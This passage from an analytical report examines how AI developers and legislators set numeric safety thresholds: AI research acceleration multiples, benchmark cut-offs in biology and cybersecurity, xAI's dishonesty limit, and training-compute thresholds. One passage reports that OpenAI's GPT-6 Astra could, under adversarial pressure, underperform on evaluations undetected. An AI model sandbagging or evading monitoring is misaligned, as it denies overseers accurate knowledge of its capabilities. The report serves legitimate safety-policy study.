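| OpenAI, 2025 | A model generation in one fifth of the time | 2024 | 5 | 2.4 months |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster progress | Past rates | About 2 | About 6 months |

With Anthropic's ninefold baseline, OpenAI's multiple of five would mean growth of about 59,000-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold for a multiple of two.

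Thresholds with the same multiple can also differ. Suppose heavier investment has made progress 1.5 times as fast as the 2018–2024 average, with no help from AI. Under the 2025 definition, AI would have to raise that speed by a third, to twice the 2018–2024 average. Under the July 2026 definition, progress would have to reach three times that average.

Anthropic added the second baseline in July because its April wording left one case unclear. If AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere, progress could be twice as fast as it would be without AI, yet no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the trend might simply continue. The threshold now also requires progress at double the fastest rate that the company has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. This fits the worry about safeguards, since a constant pace leaves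 testers as much time as before. But it makes the threshold harder to cross, and it would exclude a company that had come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without speeding up.

The consequences of crossing the threshold have also changed. In 2025 Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security for a model past this threshold, which would protect it against theft by states. Anthropic now only recommends that the industry as a whole adopt comparable security. The multiple stayed at two. If Anthropic had derived it from the harm that remains after safeguards, it would probably have changed when the safeguards did.

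A model also crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5". Anthropic doesn't explain the figure. One reason to allow some extra cost is that AI tends to get cheaper. If the cost of a given ability fell threefold a year, a fivefold gap would close in about 18 months, so the allowance would work as an early warning. At the same rate, a factor of three would give a year's warning and a factor of ten about two years.

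### Why twice the productivity is not twice the progress

Anthropic's February 2026 wording could be read as a threshold for doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in overall AI capabilities. The company explains in its policy that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

The difference can be very large. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model AI research as a combination of human labour, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. If a company divides its budget efficiently, a 1% increase in one input raises total research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of spending, so an input that takes a third of the budget would add a third of a percent.

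By one estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. On that basis, doubling every researcher's output raises total research effort by only about 26%, because the developer has no more computing power for experiments. Faster researchers also don't directly increase the compute used for training, which accounts for half of the progress in Anthropic's ninefold example.

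The table below combines these two effects, on the assumption that training compute keeps growing threefold a year and that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to research effort.

| Researchers' productivity | Total research effort | Yearly growth in effective compute | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 9-fold | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.26 | 12-fold | 1.13 |
| 4 times | 1.59 | 17-fold | 1.29 |
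| 10 times | 2.15 | 32-fold | 1.58 |
| 27 times | 3 | 81-fold | 2 |

The bottom rows are very rough, since salaries would not remain a third of the budget through such a large change. Progress could be slower than the table suggests, because discoveries tend to get harder to make and researchers may run short of experiments to learn from. It could be faster if AI helps people choose better experiments, or if better models earn money that pays for more compute. Even so, a developer whose staff become twice as productive is probably far from doubling the pace of AI progress.

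### How long safeguards take

If the concern is that capabilities will advance faster than safeguards, the right multiple depends on how long safeguards take to develop. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new generation of models arrives every six months and its safeguards take three months. If the pace doubles, a generation arrives every three months and the safety team has no slack. At any faster pace, the team falls behind. The limit would be 5 times the original pace if safeguards took 1.2 months, and 1.5 times if they took four months.

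| Time needed for each generation's safeguards | Pace at which the slack runs out |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1.2 months | 5 times |

Past the limit, delays accumulate. At three times the original pace, a generation arrives every two months, so a team that needs three months to prepare safeguards for each one falls another month behind every time. Safeguards for the sixth generation would be ready eight months after it arrived, compared with three months for the first. The developer would have to hold back its models, release them with weaker protection or add staff.

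Anthropic's first policy called for testing every three months. In October 2024, the company changed the interval to six months because the shorter one led teams to test often at the expense of more thorough testing and better methods. If thorough testing took more than three months and generations arrived every six, the limit was below two, since doubling the pace would have brought a new generation every three months. This evidence is two years old, and Anthropic has since grown and may have automated more of the work.

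Some parts of the current process are faster. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. If a new generation of models arrives every six months, a three-month reporting cycle would keep up until the pace doubled, and a 30-day review would keep up until it rose about sixfold. A developer could therefore justify quite different multiples from the same policy, depending on which step it considered essential.

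AI can also speed up safety work. If the tools that double the pace of research also halve the time safeguards take, the team keeps up as well as before. This is a good objection to any fixed multiple, but it is weaker for steps that depend on people outside the company, such as recruiting volunteers for a trial. Cunningham and colleagues also worry that regulators, courts and democratic procedures would lag behind rapid progress. If the relevant safeguard is a law that takes two years to pass, the present pace may already be too fast.

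A full derivation would also need an estimate of the harm that each month of delay in safeguards adds, which depends on what the models can do. A three-month delay is much worse if the model helps novices make weapons than if it writes slightly better code.

Anthropic has published the arithmetic that turns a doubling into 81-fold or 1,000-fold growth, but no calculation showing why the multiple should be two. That multiple and the factor of 5 for cost both belong in the grade "no reason given", based on the published record. The same appears to be true of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's multiples. OpenAI's higher figure could make sense for a level that requires safeguards during development, since a company would want strong evidence before accepting such a demanding requirement. The company would then need a lower multiple, or another test, to get a warning in time.

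### The point at which feedback sustains itself

Anthropic says its threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve AI systems in a loop. This suggests basing the threshold instead on the point at which progress would keep accelerating even if the developer hired nobody and bought no more compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*.

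In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They measure each step as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

strength = return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms

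If the strength is below one, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the acceleration fades, while above one each round is larger. A threshold of one therefore follows from the model, but a threshold at a doubling of research speed does not.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5. The loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

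The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56. A strength of one would have required about a twelvefold gain over the same period.

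This conclusion depends heavily on the input values. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and note that research effort rises by less than workers' productivity because labour is only one input to research. They also cite much higher estimates of algorithmic progress than the one they use. The table shows the loop recalculated with alternative values from their review of the evidence.

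| Assumption | Gain needed per index point | Estimated gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's central figures | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Labour makes up only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year, not 3-fold | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |

In the last row, the loop already sustains itself. That case is probably too pessimistic, because it combines a high estimate of algorithmic progress with an inflated estimate of productivity. But it shows that the available data are not enough to determine whether the loop already sustains itself. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The loop also appears to be getting stronger as models become more useful for research.

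The pace of algorithmic progress can double before the feedback loop reaches the self-sustaining point, which is a strength of one. Suppose the loop has a strength of one half, while staff and experimental compute keep growing as before. Each improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another half as large, then one a quarter as large, and so on, which adds up to twice the original. With training compute fixed and the elasticities constant, algorithmic progress would settle at double the pace it would have had without feedback. A fivefold pace corresponds to a strength of 0.8, which is also below the self-sustaining point.

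A twofold threshold could therefore work as an early warning of self-sustaining acceleration. A doubling that then levelled off would also trigger it, which is presumably why Anthropic added the condition that the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The self-sustaining point also has weaknesses as a safety threshold. A loop just above that point might accelerate so slowly that safeguards could keep up for years, while a temporary spurt from a loop below it might outpace them within months. Cunningham and colleagues consider such spurts likely, because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others, and the remaining parts will hold progress back. The acceleration could also be mostly limited to skills that are easy to check, such as mathematics and coding. The self-sustaining point is better reasoned than a round number, but it describes research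 and doesn't include any estimate of harm.

### How Anthropic judges the threshold

In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold by either route. It judged the model to be about as capable at AI research as Claude Mythos 5, not close to substituting for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, and below the threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

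To reach the last of these conclusions, a developer has to estimate how fast AI is progressing, how fast it would have progressed without help from AI, and how much of the difference automation explains. The developer can't observe the progress that would have happened without AI, and estimates of actual progress vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year once every stage of training is included, and another that they improve 10-fold. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the higher estimate implies an overall pace about 39% faster than the lower one. This is a reason to prefer a multiple of two to 1.5, because a developer could reach 1.5 largely by switching estimates.

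Companies can measure their own research more directly, but these measurements don't track progress itself. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean better research, and some of it may be code that nobody would have bothered to write before. In another of Anthropic's comparisons, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This comparison comes closer to measuring the skill that matters, but it doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive.

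In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI had increased their productivity by 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of the gains in such surveys hard to interpret, though the upward trend is clear. They would prefer a controlled trial of how much research improves when people get a more capable model. They also ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no data on spending on running AI researchers, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

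Anthropic has acknowledged similar difficulties. Its 2025 policy had a lower threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk without waiting for a clear result. The current policy has no threshold at that level, although Anthropic suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be worth adding.

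Waiting for a clear result is also riskier here than with most thresholds. If the pace of progress doubles and Anthropic takes six months to confirm it, AI will by then have advanced as much as it ordinarily would in a year. The policy allows for this by counting a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes, but expectations depend more on judgement.

Outsiders have little chance to check that judgement early. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so if it wrongly concludes that none has, the required outside review does not take place. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees parts of the policy, can request a review at any time, and at least 200 employees see the full report.

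## Benchmark scores and human baselines as cut-offs

Benchmark scores look more objective than a company's own estimate of how far AI has sped up its research, because different companies can run the same test and compare results. Developers rely heavily on benchmarks. In 2025, Ho and Berg found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

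It takes several choices to turn a score into a safety trigger. The developer picks a test that resembles part of a threat model, then tries to get the model's best performance by removing its refusals and giving it tools and good prompts. It decides how to count repeated attempts. Finally, it sets a cut-off and decides what a score above it means. Anthropic published many of these choices in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The company has since changed its approach, but the card remains a good record of how a developer picked its numbers:

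| Test | Cut-off | Anchor | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | Average score of expert virologists | Above the cut-off |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Human scores | Reached on three |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | As good as experts or better on 27 of 33 | Experts' answers, plus a round 80% | 17 of 33 |
| Long-form virology tasks | Below 50% rules out ASL-3, above 80% rules it in | Round numbers | 83% and 72% |
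| Creative biology | None | The previous model's score | 45%, against 41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Hard software repairs | More than half of 42 problems | The word "majority" in the capability threshold | 16.6 of 42 on average |
| Removing near-duplicate data | Success in 20% of attempts | No reason given | 33% |

### Experts as the reference point

SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model can troubleshoot practical laboratory problems whose answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. Anthropic used that average as its cut-off.

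The experts' score is low partly because of the marking. In the version Anthropic used, an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. If each question contained five statements, a virologist who judged each one correctly 74% of the time would get 22% of the questions right. One who judged 86% of the statements correctly would get 47% right, so a 12-percentage-point improvement in judgement would more than double the score. The comparison between model and expert still holds, because the same rule applies to both, but it is hard to tell how much a given margin above 22.1% matters.

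The virologists also answered only questions in their own specialities, while a model answers all the questions. A model that matches their score therefore has broader knowledge than any one of them.

Anthropic set a much more demanding standard for its 33 questions on biological weapons, which Deloitte wrote. A model had to match or beat experts with relevant PhDs on more than 80% of the questions, which means at least 27. A model exactly as good as the experts would probably do so on about half, or somewhat more if ties were common. Opus 4 did so on 17, so it was already close to the experts' level when Anthropic described it as well below the threshold of concern. It might have passed by the standard Anthropic used for the VCT, which only required equalling the average expert. Anthropic doesn't explain in the card why it required parity on one test and clear superiority on the other. It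 also considered the scores on the Deloitte questions unreliable, because people had graded the answers by hand.

For LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's set of multiple-choice questions about biology research, Anthropic set the cut-off at human-level performance on all four of the parts it used. Opus 4 reached that level in understanding protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning, but fell far below it in interpreting figures. A model could therefore become superhuman at three of these skills without reaching the cut-off. Requiring all four would make sense if an attacker needed the model for each of them, but a novice with a science degree may be able to read a figure without help. Anthropic also ran the test without search or bioinformatics tools, so the scores may understate what the model could do with them.

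These cut-offs belong in the grade "anchored to a reference point". An expert's score is a sensible anchor for a threat model in which attackers lack expertise, and it is better than a number unrelated to human performance. But Anthropic published no estimate of how much more often attacks would succeed if novices had an expert's answers, so readers can't tell from the card whether the cut-off should be half the experts' score or twice it.

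### Round numbers and a test without a pass mark

In the long-form virology tasks, a model had to design a workflow and laboratory protocols, and it succeeded only if it completed every part accurately. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out ASL-3, a score above 80% as ruling it in, and a score in between as requiring more evaluation. The card gives no reason for either threshold.

The meaning of the figures also depends on how many attempts the model gets. On one of the two tasks, Anthropic measured how often at least one of five attempts succeeded. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a model that succeeds on 13% of single attempts would score 50%, and one that succeeds on 28% would score 80%. Counting the best of five is cautious, because a real attacker might not know which of the five plans was good.

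For SecureBio's "creative biology" questions, by contrast, Anthropic preferred the average score, reasoning that an attacker could not verify which answers were correct. The questions concern the engineering of harmless organisms and serve as a weak proxy for designing new weapons. Opus 4 averaged 45% on them, but it scored 81% if Anthropic counted its best answer to each question out of 30 attempts.

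Anthropic acknowledged that it was unclear where to set a passing score for this test. It expected a model with a low score to be no help with creative weapons development, but it could not say what a high score implied for its threat model. No human scores existed yet, but SecureBio's researchers guessed that experts would get about 10%, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already exceeded. Anthropic therefore compared new models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and treated a similar score as weak evidence that they were below ASL-4. It also warned that comparing each model with the last could hide a gradual rise past an important threshold. For example, if each generation scored four points more than the last, each would look similar to its predecessor, but after ten such increases the score would be 40 points higher.

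The cut-off for software repairs came from the wording of the capability threshold. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could reliably complete a majority of the tasks that would take a junior engineer two to eight hours, and it translated "majority" into more than 50%. The match is loose, since the 42 problems were estimated to take people more than an hour, and some may have been much easier than the tasks the threshold describes. The number can still be traced to the definition, but the definition is not based on a calculation of harm.

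### From a test score to a higher chance of harm

A model that matches an expert on a test raises the chance of an attack only if it also matches the expert on the parts of the work that the test leaves out, a novice can follow its advice, and a lack of advice is one of the things that has been stopping attackers. Thousands of people already have the expertise and almost none of them attempt an attack, so the added risk depends on how many people have the intent but lack the knowledge.

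Tests differ in how much of the first step they cover. Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative than LAB-Bench or the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that they compare to a science quiz. In one part of LAB-Bench, the model must find an error that the test's designers inserted into a published protocol, but an attacker could look up the correct version. None of these tests requires anyone to handle equipment or gain access to a laboratory, and virologists describe suitable laboratories as expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

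Ho and Berg argue that low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide a novice through it, while a model that answers them well may or may not be able to. In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would substantially help an attacker. A model that would help passes the test 95% of the time, and one that wouldn't passes 60% of the time, because the test leaves out the hardest practical problems. A pass then raises the developer's estimate from 20% to about 28%, while a fail lowers it to about 3%.

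| Result | Chance that the model would help, before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | 20% | 3% |
| Passes | 20% | 28% |

As models improve, even those that would offer little practical help start to pass nearly every time. Once they too pass 95% of the time, a pass leaves the estimate unchanged at 20%.

A low score is reassuring only if it reflects what the model can do. In one of its evaluations, SecureBio found that two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two biology tests. A model that refuses 60% of the questions can't score more than 40% however much it knows, so SecureBio corrects for refusals before comparing scores. Deliberate underperformance is harder to correct for. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring in adversarial tests,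 it could underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI doesn't claim that Astra does this on its own initiative, but the finding weakens the case for ruling out a dangerous capability on the basis of a low score alone.

Ho and Berg think that outscoring experts on the VCT lends special credibility to the claim that models could help amateurs, because the test is difficult and covers practical knowledge, though they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from question-and-answer tests. A developer could measure how much an expert's advice helps novices by running a laboratory trial in which some of them can consult a human virologist. The expert baseline would then correspond to a known amount of uplift. To estimate harm, the developer would still need the probability of an attack, for which forecasters have offered estimates.

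### When models passed

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already exceeded the 22.1% cut-off, and Anthropic had released it with the baseline ASL-2 safeguards. Sonnet 4 also exceeded the cut-off and stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic responded to these scores by calling the test saturated. It said the same of the data task, where Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, and said that test was no longer valid for ruling out the capability.

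This was reasonable for tests meant only to rule a threshold out. When a model passes one, the developer loses a reason for reassurance and has to look at other evidence. The virology tasks are a harder case because they had a rule-in limit. Opus 4 scored 83% on one of them, above the 80% meant to establish ASL-3 capabilities, but Anthropic concluded only that its concern had increased and that it couldn't rule ASL-3 out. This made no practical difference, because the model got ASL-3 safeguards anyway. But Anthropic had defined the limit as decisive and then treated it as one piece of evidence among several.

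A benchmark can be called "saturated" because models have passed the human baseline or because they are close to a perfect score. Anthropic applied the word to the VCT in the first sense. Ho and Berg, writing a few weeks later, used the second sense and listed the VCT as the only one of the three most common biological benchmarks that was not largely saturated. Models were still far from a perfect score, so the test could still distinguish between them. Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 48%, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks such results, and SecureBio has since reported a new record from an unreleased model. Anthropic could have set a second cut-off at 40% or 60%, but it would have needed a new justification, because experts' scores don't show how far above the experts a model has to be before it becomes dangerous.

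Tests can become less useful in other ways too. Anthropic worked with Faculty.ai on computational biology tasks whose lower and upper limits were chosen with outside help. Models sometimes did very well by finding the answers in the scientific literature or recalling them from training, rather than by using the skill the tasks were meant to measure.

Anthropic's later system cards depend less on fixed cut-offs. Since adopting version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, the company has put less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out results and more on overall risk assessments, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. In May 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.8 largely by whether it was more capable than the company's best model. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi complains that the tests of autonomous work are now fully saturated and that the company is judging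 by impressions, with no sign of a fix.

Anthropic's biological tests now focus on whether models can replace or greatly accelerate experts. The newest automated test of this that MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* could find was an RNA design task from May 2026. Anthropic still relied on its existing tests when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

A score doesn't determine which safeguards a model gets, either. Anthropic released that model in two forms, Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

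### Scores written into the framework

Anthropic kept its cut-offs in system cards, where it could revise them with each model. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) put two numerical limits in the policy itself, and its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) repeated them. To be released, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test xAI developed with SecureBio. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

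The 1-in-20 limit measures whether safeguards work, while most benchmark cut-offs measure what a model can do. Measuring safeguards is useful because a dangerous model that refuses reliably may do little harm. But the limit is the same for every model, however useful its answers are. A weak model that answered 10% of restricted questions would fail, while a far more capable one that answered 4% would pass, even though the capable model might help an attacker much more.

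The effect of a 5% answer rate also depends on how people use the model. If refusals were independent, someone who asked a question in 14 different ways would have a slightly better than even chance of getting an answer. In practice, a model may always refuse some questions and always answer others. The safety of an average below 5% would then depend on whether the answered questions were trivial or all concerned the step on which attackers usually fail.

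In its December framework, xAI describes the stages of developing a biological weapon at which it restricts help, having identified them with outside specialists. This threat model can explain which questions count as restricted, but not why the limit is 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 200, so on the published record the number is graded "no reason given". The Future of Life Institute noted that neither limit in the August version was connected to a specific threat scenario or to particular safeguards. xAI also listed the VCT, the WMDP and two other benchmarks without cut-offs, and said it planned to add more thresholds.

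The limit for dishonesty is harder to defend. A model could lie under pressure 49% of the time and pass. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the MASK benchmark has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. MASK measures a tendency that would be worrying in a more powerful system, but xAI gave no reason to think that loss of control becomes unacceptably likely when a model lies half the time.

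xAI did not apply the limits strictly. When it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, it said the MASK results raised no serious concerns because few people would use the model as a general assistant. The framework contained no exception for coding models, as AI Lab Watch pointed out, and xAI didn't say whether the model had met the 1-in-20 limit. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even when testers tried to trick it into answering.

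xAI (2026) dropped both limits in the version of its framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. The company now promises to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, compare the result with acceptance criteria that include a safety margin, and make a final decision that reflects an "overall judgment" of the evidence. This process is closer to a derivation than the old limits were. But xAI has published no figures for the criteria, and outsiders no longer have the two old limits, which were weak but could be compared with test results.

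In December 2025, METR named Magic as the other developer whose policy relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Magic describes its most dangerous capability levels in words; one example is a model that enables a non-expert to synthesise a viable pandemic agent. It committed to developing detailed tests for these levels before deploying frontier coding models.

For a company whose models are well behind the best, a general benchmark can show when to start such expensive testing. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for these companies, allows a model to be considered safe on the basis of cheap tests alone if it scores below a general capability threshold and meets other conditions. This kind of cut-off needs much less justification than one that triggers safeguards, because the company can set it well below any level that seems dangerous and risk only paying for some unnecessary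 tests.

### Cybersecurity and the case of Astra

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity has no score attached. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

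This definition is easier to test directly than its biological counterparts. Nobody can ethically check whether a model helps people build a weapon, so developers use written questions instead. In cybersecurity, testers can give a model a copy of a real browser and see whether its exploit works, without knowing how a human expert would have done. xAI, by contrast, used a human comparison in December 2025. It relied on ordinary refusals to guard against cyberattacks because outside tests had placed its models below the level of a human professional.

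OpenAI took 25 days to move Astra from "cannot rule out" to Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and experts' assessments, but gave no scores. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

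The evidence in OpenAI's September announcement came from benchmarks and hands-on work by experts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze. The fall from 100% may reflect memorised answers, harder flaws or both. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

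In the expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in a well-defended operating system and used them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. These results are much closer to the definition than any benchmark score is, and they would have been persuasive even if Astra had done poorly on ExploitBench.

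The published evidence still does not fully match the definition. The definition requires success against "many" critical systems, but OpenAI described in detail attacks on one browser and one operating system. It also requires exploits "without human intervention". Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that Astra could work "without a person guiding each step", which would allow occasional human help, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, and classifying Astra as Critical was the cautious choice, but the company had to decide for itself how many systems counted as "many".

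Neither OpenAI's definition nor its published evidence includes an estimate of harm. The damage from a model that can break into browsers depends on how many attackers get access to it, how many defenders use it to find the same flaws first, and how quickly software companies fix them.

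## Training compute cut-offs

Developers have to estimate a model's training compute to plan and pay for the training run, so they have a figure before there is a model to test with benchmarks or uplift trials. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States use training compute to decide which models face their strictest rules.

### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate training compute by multiplying the speed of their chips by the time they run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that speed, 5,300 chips would need ten weeks to reach 10^25 operations. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

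Developers can also work from the model's design. For most language models, a good approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the values that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists the same figure.

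No standard method exists for counting training compute, but Heim and Koessler consider the details unimportant because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 20% error equals about seven weeks of growth. An error of that size matters little to a regulator watching the whole industry, but it matters more to a company whose model is measured at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because it could decide whether the model exceeds a 10^25 cut-off.

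A bigger disagreement is over which operations to count. A recital of the EU AI Act counts everything meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main large run. They argue that the known relationship between compute and performance concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute, and that companies fine-tune the same model too often to recount each time. The 1% figure is out of date, because developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training. Counting only pre-training could now miss a large share of the total.

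Improvements after pre-training also matter more than would be expected from the compute they use. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that they can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with between 5 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 operations could then match an unimproved model trained with 10^25. Heim and Koessler would allow for this when setting the threshold, which makes it harder to set.

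### Why laws use compute

Training compute matters for safety because models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage through misuse or failure. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these correlations is imperfect. If each were 0.8, and each quantity depended only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for about a quarter of the variation in risk.

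The practical advantages of using training compute are stronger. A developer could deliberately make a model do badly on a benchmark to escape regulation, but using less compute with the same algorithms makes the model worse. Cloud companies can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its training data. So far, however, regulators have relied on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no independent technical system for checking reported compute in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom. A developer might also stay under a threshold by splitting a run between providers or by training a small model on a large one's answers.

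Compute also tracks cost. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute for a 10^25 run would cost about $7 million, and for a 10^26 run about $70 million. These estimates rest on optimistic assumptions and exclude staff and earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small companies.

### The figures in law

| Law or order | Threshold in operations | What it triggers |
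|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | A presumption of systemic risk; the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity |
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 | Notice to the government, with reports on security and the results of safety testing |
| US AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | 10^26 | Controls on the model under export rules |
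| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Coverage by the law; large developers must publish a framework |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Coverage by the law, with similar duties |

The European threshold creates a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model is an exception. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and his administration later dropped the Diffusion Framework. The two state laws define catastrophic harm in deaths and dollars, but neither connects that definition to its compute threshold.

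The 2023 order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. It also covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, fast enough to reach 10^26 in about 12 days.

Heim and Koessler argue that, all else equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. The American executive order mostly required companies to report information, and its threshold was 10^26 operations, while the EU's AI Act requires much more and has a threshold of 10^25. If both figures came from the same estimate of danger, the lighter requirements would normally have the lower threshold, though European lawmakers may simply tolerate less risk.

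The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute also cost more than $100 million. The two thresholds were close at 2024 prices, but they move apart as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. After one doubling, $100 million would buy nearly 3 × 10^26 operations, so the cost threshold would determine which models were covered.

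### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Gupta and colleagues compiled estimates for prominent models of 2023 and early 2024. Five of the largest show where the legal thresholds fell:

| Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Claude 2 | 3.9 × 10^24 | No | No |
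| Falcon-180B | 3.8 × 10^24 | No | No |

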